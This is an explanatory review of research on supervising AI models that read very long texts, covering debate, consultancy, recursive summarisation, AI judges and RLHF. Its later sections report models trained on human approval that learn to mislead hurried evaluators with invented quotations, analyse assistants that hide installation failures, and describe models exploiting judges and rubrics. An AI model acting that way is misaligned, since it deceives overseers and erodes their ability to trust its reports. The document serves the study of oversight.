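Debate was also compared with three kinds of consultancy. With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's scores from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. When the judge read both consultants together, accuracy was 75%, and with debate it was 77%. Hearing both sides therefore accounts for seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant. The other two may come from training the debaters against an opponent. They probably do not come from rebuttals, because judges were just as accurate when each debater spoke only once.

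### Why the first experiments failed

According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael and colleagues attributed their success to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates. Later evidence does not support this very well. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions, and that the model judge was most accurate after one or two rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in tasks the judge could see (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026).

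Debating skill better explains the difference between the model debates of 2023 and 2024. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to appear. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also credit the later successes to more persuasive debaters. But skill explains the first failures less easily, because those debaters were professional writers. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of their arguments above seven out of ten on average.

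The most likely explanation is that the experiments compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and excerpts for both answers even when they saw no arguments. The comparison judges in the later experiments either had no text or heard from a consultant who chose what to reveal, so debate gave judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked. If Khan and colleagues had compared debates with quotations alone from both sides, as Parrish and colleagues did, debate would have come out worse in their experiment too.

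Elasky and colleagues similarly suggest that some of debate's gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, because debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Retrieval would still be valuable to the manager with a million tokens of contracts, whose main difficulty is finding the right page.

### A consultant who is wrong half of the time

All the consultants in these comparisons defended the wrong answer half the time. In the replies to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), one of the debate experimenters explains why. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, without supervising the model. Even odds also make it easier to detect a difference between two methods.

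The even split makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that is usually right. Michael and colleagues' judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Since they averaged 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct one. With consultants who were right 90% of the time, the same judges would score about 85%, slightly more than the 84% they achieved with debate. (They would probably also become more trusting and miss more lies.)

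However, judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers in debates, compared with 60% of those that consultants defended. This difference does not depend on how often the consultant is right.

A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But a chatbot, unlike the consultant, normally chooses its own answer. Roger proposes letting the consultant choose too and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is usually easier to defend, even a model with bad intentions would learn to tell it.

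In one of his examples, the judge understands only Spanish, but the consultant doesn't know this, and few of the passages are in Spanish. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the quotations are unreadable to them, so accuracy stays close to 50%. A consultant that can choose its answer does best by always choosing the true one, in case the judge does understand, so the judge gets the right answer every time.

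Another reply is that a judge who hears only one argument may find a false claim as plausible as a true one. For example, a non-mathematician might accept a proof that the square root of three is rational, and notice the problem only after seeing a proof that it is irrational. A deceptive consultant that is free to choose its answer will always choose the false one when it is more convincing. Roger thought it 70% likely that his method would beat debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant properly. None of the QuALITY experiments described above tested this.

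Random assignment also leaves out a bias that supervisors face in practice. Recchia and colleagues point out that a supervisor often knows which answer the model really gave and expects it to be right.

### When a little checking makes things worse

The manager, unlike a judge in a hidden-text experiment, can open the contracts and check some of the debaters' claims. A small experiment suggests that such checking can backfire. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about page-long descriptions of fictional continents. The judge had not read the descriptions but could ask another model whether the text supported particular statements.

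When a third copy of the same model judged, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates if the judge could not check anything. This rose to 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. With 20 checks, the dishonest debater lost all 39 debates. A much smaller judge did worse throughout, and the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates with no checks and 26.1% with two.

Sometimes the checking model rejected a claim that was true or nearly true. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The correct answer was that the text didn't address the question, but the checking model answered no, which damaged the honest debater's case.

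In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that side more. Verified quotations carry the same risk. For example, the quotation about the ship's displeased masters would pass any check, and a judge might take that as support for the bounty hunters. Checks are most useful when the judge picks a claim that would change the verdict if it were false.

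### Beyond short stories

The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiments have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and a current model can read roughly 140 times as much. The researchers leave open whether their results would hold for much larger bodies of evidence. No known debate experiment since then has used texts of that size.

Longer texts make selective quotation easier. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' study showed judges about 970 characters of an average story, or 3.5%. The same amount of quotation would show the manager about 0.02% of the contracts. Michael and colleagues expect that judges would find it even harder to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who had more text to draw on. In a debate, the opponent could still quote that evidence, but would have to find one relevant line in a million tokens instead of a few thousand.

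In a debate about the contracts, the manager would depend on both models' searches. One model would have to argue that some customer can cancel after a sale, even if it had found no clause that allows this. It might then quote a clause that only looks relevant, and its opponent would have to find the definition or amendment that shows the clause does not apply.

If a model searches for a clause and reports finding nothing, its report is stronger evidence that the clause does not exist when the model is better at searching. Suppose the manager starts out 90% sure that no such clause exists. If the model would find an existing clause 80% of the time, its failure to find one raises the manager's confidence to about 98%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the manager's confidence rises to about 93%. Experiments with short stories cannot establish which of these detection rates is closer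 for a million tokens of contracts.

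## Can the reading be handed to other AI models?

Other models can do much of the reading when each part of a text makes sense on its own and a simple rule combines the results, as in counting contracts. They are less dependable when the importance of one passage depends on another far away. People have mainly delegated reading by dividing a text among many readers or by asking a second model to read all of it and judge the first model's answer. Either way, someone still needs a reason to trust the models that did the reading.

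### A summary of summaries

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, nevertheless used it to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program first cut each book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens. The model then worked its way up:

1. It summarised each section in at most 128 tokens.
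2. It summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20 per book.
3. It summarised those in groups of up to eight.
4. It combined the few that remained into a summary of the whole book, at most 384 tokens long.

At each step, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some idea of what had happened before.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and then choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was either one section or one group of lower-level summaries, so they didn't need to know the book. Writing one example or comparing three summaries took 10 to 15 minutes, whereas reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took at least another hour.

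Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. The whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries from any single step, because they contained the errors of every level. People who approved each step would therefore have overrated the final summary.

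### What gets lost on the way up

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of keeping an important detail. The detail then survives three steps 86% of the time, and the book summariser's four steps 81% of the time. If an answer depends on two such details from different sections, and the model loses them independently, both survive the four steps 66% of the time.

Those figures hold only if the model recognises the detail as important. A summary of 384 tokens is about 0.3% as long as the book, so the model has to drop almost everything. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. If it has a 5% chance of being included in the first round of summaries, its chance of reaching the final summary is about 4%. Wu and colleagues also describe themes that build up through many small hints, such as growing love or resentment, where no single hint belongs in a chapter summary. A person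 can therefore be right to approve each summary even though the summary of the book leaves out its main theme.

A lack of context can also introduce errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the next-level summary against this one would find the proposal in both. Wu and colleagues thought that letting people consult the original text might have reduced such errors, but it would have made the task harder, and their models could not process enough text to help.

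*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that let the model return to the original text. The model divided a text into pages and wrote a shortened version of each, marked with its page number. When it received a question, it read all the shortened versions and chose which pages to reread in full. On QuALITY, this worked better than giving the same model the complete story, even though the story fitted into its context window. But because the model chose pages by their shortened versions, it could still miss a clue that the shortening had removed.

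The manager can avoid some of this loss by asking the question before the reading starts. If a model reads one contract to find out whether the customer can cancel after a sale, it only has to report yes or no and quote the clause, and nobody needs to summarise that report again. The model will still give the wrong answer if the right to cancel comes from a separate agreement it has not seen.

### Splitting a text among copies of a model

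Many current AI agents still rely on summaries. When the context window fills up, the model summarises what it has read and continues from the summary. Sandlund describes this method, known as compaction, as the default in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It works only if the model can safely forget some of the earlier details.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the text outside the model instead. At first, the model sees little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces. The code can also send the pieces to other copies of a model, then store and combine their answers. For the 400 contracts, a few lines of code could send each one to a model with the same question and count the yes answers.

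The table gives scores out of 100 for systems based on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read the pieces in the recursive system. An even smaller model wrote the summaries for compaction, which put that method at a disadvantage.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Combine facts from several of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (text too long) | 70.5 | 91.3 |
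| Oolong: classify and count items | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Oolong: find pairs of items that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

For the 1,000 documents, keeping the text outside the model mattered most. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.0. The copies helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line. Without them, the recursive system's score for classifying and counting fell from 56 to 36, and another model that Zhang and colleagues tested matched keywords instead.

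The costs suggest that the system did not read everything. It spent an average of $0.99 on each question about the 1,000 documents, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read them all would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The model often guessed which documents were relevant and searched for those. Searching this way saves money when the answer is somewhere in the text, but it is a poor basis for telling the manager that no contract contains a certain clause.

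Models also need to learn how to delegate. When Sandlund let Claude Opus 4.6 pass tasks to copies of itself, the model created so many copies that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and it still counted too many items. For most text lengths above 40,000 tokens, the small model that Sandlund trained to delegate scored about as well on Oolong as GPT-5.4 did with the whole text.

One of Sandlund's training questions shows why delegation is difficult. It asks in how many sections of a text the sentences with a proper noun outnumber those without. If each copy reports only how many such sections it found in its own part, the total may be wrong, because a section can begin in one copy's part and end in the next. Each copy has to report both sentence counts for every section. If the first model gives the wrong instruction, the answer will be wrong even if every copy follows that instruction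 correctly.

### What a person can inspect afterwards

The book summariser keeps all its intermediate summaries. Someone who doubts a fact in the final summary can look for it one level down, then in the group below that, and so on to the original section. Under the length limits above, this means reading at most about 5,000 tokens, which takes a quarter of an hour. An omission is harder to trace because nothing in the final summary shows where to look. Reading all 200 section summaries would take over an hour and still not show what the first step had left out.

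A recursive system leaves a record of its code, the question sent to each copy of the model, and the answers. The copy in charge does not see how the others reached their answers because, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, each works in its own context and returns only its result. However, developers can save the complete sequence of text for people to examine.

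The code would be particularly useful to the manager, or to a colleague who can program. In a few minutes, either could use it to check whether the system read all 400 contracts or only searched them for the word "cancel", which would miss any contract that grants the right to cancel in different words.

The manager cannot tell from the code whether each copy understood its contract. In an hour, the manager could reread eight of the 400, the same 2% as without any help. It might be better to spend the hour slipping in 20 contracts known to contain a right to cancel, some in unusual wording. If the copies found the right in only 15 of these, the manager would have good reason to doubt a report that none of the other contracts contain one.

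When enough copies of a model work on a task, the record of what they write becomes too long for a person to read. According to Sandlund, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Anyone who wanted to check everything those agents wrote would need help from another model.

### Judges that read the whole text

The manager could also give a second model the contracts and the first model's answer, and ask it whether the answer is right. In the debate experiments on QuALITY, a model judge that could read the whole story chose correctly between two answers 92.5% of the time. Model judges have done worse on tests designed to be difficult for them.

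*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test built from 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries. An AI judge reads the source text, about 1,000 tokens on average, and picks the better of the two. It sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

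That average includes judgments of conciseness, which matter little for oversight and on which o1 did very badly. When one of two answers to a question contained claims that the source did not support, o1 identified the better answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for summaries. When the source did not answer the question, o1 preferred the response that admitted this over an invented answer only 48.4% of the time. A judge with the same weakness might reject a correct report that the contracts contain no right to cancel.

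The judges also made some correct choices for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct choices. Counting only choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Judges also tended to do worse as the texts grew longer, and the length of the answers mattered more than the length of the source.

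*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which contains 1,944 expert judgments on research reports, surveys, stories and other writing averaging about 9,250 tokens. The researchers tested eight models in up to four settings, some of which supplied grading criteria or a reference such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The best combination of model and setting agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average was 56.4%, and guessing would give about 50%. These figures slightly understate how well the models judge, because the researchers counted refusals to give a verdict, and texts too long for a model's context window, as errors.

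One of the questions was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules could have different orientations. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on orientation, which was the difficult part. The human score was 5.87, while the model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, apparently because it covered so many related topics. The order of the answers also influenced some judges. On pairs of medical reviews, GPT-5.2's verdicts were inconsistent 55.6% of the time when the researchers swapped the order.

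References helped most when the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 54.9% without help to 81.7% when the judge had the correct answer. Giving the judge the answer is useful for grading tests, but a supervisor who already had the answer would not need the judge.

Neither test quite matches the manager's problem, since the first uses short sources and the second mostly measures the quality of a long text rather than its agreement with a source. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing whether judges can find errors in reasoning about long medical, legal and academic material. It uses more than 100,000 examples labelled for six kinds of fault, including faulty logic and unsupported claims. Leading models struggled with the subtler errors. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge to search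 for evidence several times before reaching a verdict, and it consistently did better than judges that answered in one step. This suggests that searching helps a judge even when it could take in the whole text at once.

### When judges make the same mistakes

If the manager can't tell whether the first model has read the contracts correctly, they can't tell whether the judge has either. A third model could check the judge, but then somebody would have to check the third model. A second model's reading still provides some evidence, though less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

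In the earlier example, a model that would find a right to cancel 80% of the time found none, which left a 2.2% chance that the right existed. If a second, equally good model also finds none, and its misses are independent of the first model's, the chance falls to 0.4%. If the second model instead misses three quarters of what the first one misses, the chance falls only to 1.6%.

Models share many mistakes, at least on exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly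 stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Part of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. These cases will make up a larger share of the apparent errors of very accurate models.

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to approve them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. The basic measure compares this with how often it actually happens:

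similarity = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the two models match in this way on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

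The newer *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If mistakes were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

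Voting can also fail when judges agree only slightly more often than chance. For this reason, panels of three judges on ContextualJudgeBench rarely did better than their best member.

Disagreement between models may be more useful for flagging possible mistakes than for choosing an answer by vote. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not identify which one. The manager could have two models read every contract and personally read those on which they disagree. This would catch mistakes that only one model makes but miss the ones they share.

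Two AI models may share fewer reading errors than errors of knowledge. Both can get the meaning of "change of control" wrong because they were trained on the same material, but a model that skips a line on page 900 may do so by accident. When Wu and colleagues moved the boundaries between a book's sections, the same model wrote noticeably different summaries. Having the same model reread the contracts with different section boundaries might therefore catch some accidental misses.

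### When a weaker reader is enough

A judge does not always have to be as capable as the model it checks. Xu and colleagues also tested MiniCheck-7B, a small model that only detects claims a source doesn't support. It picked the more faithful answer to a question 83.2% of the time, almost as often as o1, and the more faithful summary 70.4% of the time, compared with o1's 59.2%. A specialised model can evidently compete with a much stronger general one at comparing a claim with a short source. But when the source did not contain an answer, MiniCheck picked the response that acknowledged this only 20.4% of the time.

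If the first model reports that 37 contracts let the customer cancel, a small model with a search tool could probably confirm most of the 37 clauses. The small model would also be inexpensive enough to run on the other 363 contracts several times, but if it doesn't understand how a clause lets the customer cancel, rereading it is unlikely to help.

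## What do models learn when hurried readers approve their answers?

A model trained on the approval of people who cannot check its answers may get better at winning approval without getting more answers right. This happened in an experiment on QuALITY, although flaws in the training setup probably exaggerated the effect. Developers of models that read long texts now mostly avoid the problem by using rewards that need few human readers.

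### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters, choose between two options for each QuALITY question and write an argument for its choice. They then trained it with RLHF. This usually involves a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how people would rate an answer. The first model then writes many answers, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

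Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

Afterwards, 35 people judged the model's answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. They could read from the story but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about 750 words, or 15% of a typical story. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

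| | Ratings from Khan and colleagues | Ratings from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 |

The model's accuracy barely changed. If it had not changed at all, wrong answers would account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval in the Chatbot Arena version. On the same assumption, evaluators in the other version would have approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. They were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They used the full three minutes before and after training, so carelessness does not explain this.

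The model had learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors harder to spot. It also picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, or invented them. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals could achieve, the original model argued vaguely about saved costs, while the trained model produced quotations full of economic statistics. Wen and colleagues classify these as fabricated, but the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

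In a parallel programming experiment, evaluators had ten minutes per program, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Its explanations remained unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The misleading arguments therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded.

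### What the training left out

The hurried readers judged the results but took no part in the training, and even the ratings from Khan and colleagues' experiments came from people without a time limit. The model learned to get high scores from a reward model, and what it learned also won people's approval. That finding is notable, but the model was not trained directly on hurried readers' approval.

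The reward models received the question, the options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program also cut each story down to a few hundred tokens before the model read it. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can hardly become more accurate, though it can learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

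They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also pointed out that training software commonly shortens texts. The first defence is reasonable because hidden-text experiments use the same idea, although judges in those experiments usually have verified quotations. The second is weaker because a model that has read a tenth of the story usually can't give the right answer.

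Chandna and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter either, because they tested only the Chatbot Arena version and did not show the results to people. A model with 72% accuracy still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and hurried readers might accept its wrong answers more often than they did before training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

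### When hiding a failure pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this incentive mathematically. Their evaluator sees only part of what a model did and forms a belief about the rest. The value the evaluator sees is an average over everything that could have happened:

apparent value = sum of (probability the evaluator gives each possibility × its true value)

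RLHF then favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed one program and may try to install a second. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing both programs is worth 11 points and installing only the first is worth 1. If the second installation fails, the result is worth −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the assistant has hidden it. If the log mentions only the first program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

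The table compares two situations. In one, the second installation works half of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the other, the installation works 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks that chance is 90%.

| What the assistant does | First situation: true value | Apparent value | Second situation: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
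| Stops after the first program | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second, shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second, hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the evaluator values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible error. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and training favours it over the honest attempt. Training would stop favouring it only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation.

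In the second situation, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because evaluators can at least see from the log that the assistant hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

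"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, and the best behaviour does not look best to the evaluator, the model must inflate its performance, overjustify it, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. In the contract example, a model could inflate its answer by leaving out an ambiguous clause that the manager is unlikely to find. It could overjustify by quoting 40 harmless clauses to look thorough, which would use up the manager's hour.

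Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. In Lang and colleagues' small experiments, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases. The exception was the first situation in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Developers therefore cannot tell from the ratings how much the evaluator would object to hiding one.

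### Who reads a million tokens during training?

Shortly after Google introduced the million-token Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked why its developers had used RLHF without scalable oversight methods such as debate. He reasoned that having people read a million tokens for every rating would be too expensive. The good explanation he saw was that models might apply what they learned from easier ratings to texts that nobody had checked. The bad one was that developers might not have invested enough in better methods, perhaps because the methods were unworkable or too costly.

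One reply suggested that developers were relying on the first explanation. That would be dangerous if a model behaved well only where it expected people to check. But careful supervision might be affordable. If training needed only 1,000 labels for long texts, a $2 million budget would allow $2,000 per label, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time.

In ten hours, a person can read only a fifth of a million-token text, so a full reading at the same hourly rate would cost $10,000 per label. At $16 an hour, the rate in Pang and colleagues' study, $2,000 would buy two full readings with some time to spare. The estimate is therefore plausible for novels but optimistic for texts that need an expert. The reply's author also proposed combining the 1,000 careful labels with hundreds of thousands of cheap ones. A reward model would learn to predict the cheap rating and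 then how a careful reader would correct it. The author doubted that anyone was already labelling data this carefully.

Technical reports from that period support the doubt. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls human annotation of long texts "largely impractical", so Meta used earlier versions of Llama to write most of the examples. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says Alibaba used only short instructions for reinforcement learning, because long texts were expensive to train on and few reward models could judge answers about them.

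Alibaba used human preference data with no sample longer than 8,192 tokens for its million-token models, according to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025). This still raised scores on LongBench-Chat, a test of answers about long texts, from 7.32 to 8.08 out of 10 for the smallest model and from 8.56 to 8.76 for a larger one. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) likewise found that models trained to follow instructions on short texts could do so on longer ones. But when Meta used only short examples to teach Llama 3 to follow instructions, the model became noticeably worse with long texts. Mixing in 0.1% long, machine-written examples gave the best balance between short and long texts.

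These results partly favour Wei Dai's optimistic explanation. They show that a helpful style of answering carries over from short texts to long ones, but not whether a model stays as honest about page 900 as about a page its raters had read.

### Rewards that need no human reader

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models directly on long texts, using questions with known answers. Alibaba's *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) reports that annotators struggled to write difficult questions and check the answers thoroughly when texts exceeded 32,000 tokens. Alibaba therefore used models to extract facts from documents, link them across the text and turn the links into questions. It removed questions that a model could answer without the document, then added irrelevant documents and removed questions that the model now never answered correctly. This and other filtering left 14,100 of 42,700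 questions. Their texts averaged 34,000 tokens and none exceeded 120,000, so even the longest would fill less than an eighth of a million-token window.

Other training sets insert the steps leading to the answer into the text. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes one with about 15,000 questions built around chains of random keys, in texts of 16,000 tokens. A program can then grade the answers. *LongZero* (2026) describes a rule that requires the model to put its final answer in a marked box. The box must contain the accepted answer and at most 128 additional characters, presumably to stop the model from listing every possibility.

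Such rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) therefore also rewards an answer if a model judge considers it equivalent to the reference answer. The judge doesn't have to read the document to compare the two, which removes the information gap between judge and model.

This approach has two weaknesses. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) points out the first, that rewarding only the final answer gives a model little guidance on finding the right evidence. A correct guess gets the same reward as careful reading. The second weakness is that models can learn to exploit the judge. This happened frequently in early experiments for *MEMENTO* (2026), so the researchers began screening answers for hedging, ambiguity, special symbols and excessive length before grading them. They also used a different judge for the final evaluation,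 so that tricks learned against the training judge would not inflate the results.

Known answers don't help with open-ended requests, such as a summary of the risks in a pile of contracts. For tasks that are hard to verify, the million-token model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained without the usual reward model built from many human ratings. Instead, the model itself judges answers against rubrics (lists of criteria), which requires only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that developers often document them only partly.

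Rubrics can also reward the appearance of thoroughness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge model DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred a rubric-trained model's answers to research questions over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons. But at most 1% of the preferred answers met a criterion for avoiding redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Training did raise the answers' coverage of relevant points from 51.8% to 62.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged this gain worth the extra length, but another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not.

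## Is the sheer volume of text a real oversight problem?

AI systems can produce too much work for people to supervise, even if a person could assess any single piece of it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this the central case for scalable oversight.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Shlegeris expects oversight methods to matter most when an AI takes many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand after a prohibitively long investigation. A better method then gives the same quality of checking with less human time. On this view, the manager with a million tokens of contracts has a small version of the real problem. Shlegeris agrees that oversight methods should also help in the case he says people more usually picture, where a very powerful system's actions have subtle properties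 that people cannot understand.

### A budget for each action

One reply to Shlegeris raises the question of what it means to understand an action. Another addresses this with the example of an AI that has to add a feature to a program, which it does by writing code, running tests and submitting the changes. A reviewer must judge how good the changes are and whether they do any harm, such as opening a security hole. The reviewer can look through the record of what the AI did, and doesn't need to know the best way to write the feature.

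Because there are many such actions, developers have to decide how much human labour to spend on each. Shlegeris gives no figures, but if a company's reviewers had 2,000 hours a month and its AI submitted 100,000 changes in that time, they would have 72 seconds per change. A security hole that takes three hours to recognise would be well within their ability to find, but would take 150 times as long as they have. They could give three hours to only 666 changes, or 0.7% of the total. If a new method cut the time to six minutes, they could examine 20,000.

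The budget also depends on how many human judgments training requires. If larger models learn more from each judgment, developers may do best to collect far fewer and have reviewers make each one much more carefully. With 1,000 judgments a month, the same reviewers would have two hours for each. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility. Collecting fewer judgments would help less with changes that go straight into use, because any of them can do harm, whether or not training needs a rating of it.

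More reviewers can check more actions, but they can't always check a given action sooner. Shlegeris separates these two problems because an agent may have to wait for someone to approve a risky step. Fifty people could read the manager's contracts in an hour, but none of them would have read all the contracts, and a definition in one reader's share might change the meaning of a clause in another's.

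### Actions beyond any budget

Shlegeris concedes that some actions may be impossible to assess at any price. If overseeing an action would cost more than the entire AI project, it makes no difference whether that oversight is called unaffordable or impossible. But nobody will spend nearly the whole budget on one action, so ordinary review will start to miss things well before oversight becomes that expensive. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that a normal review would miss, but implausible that it could take one that the project's whole budget could not expose.

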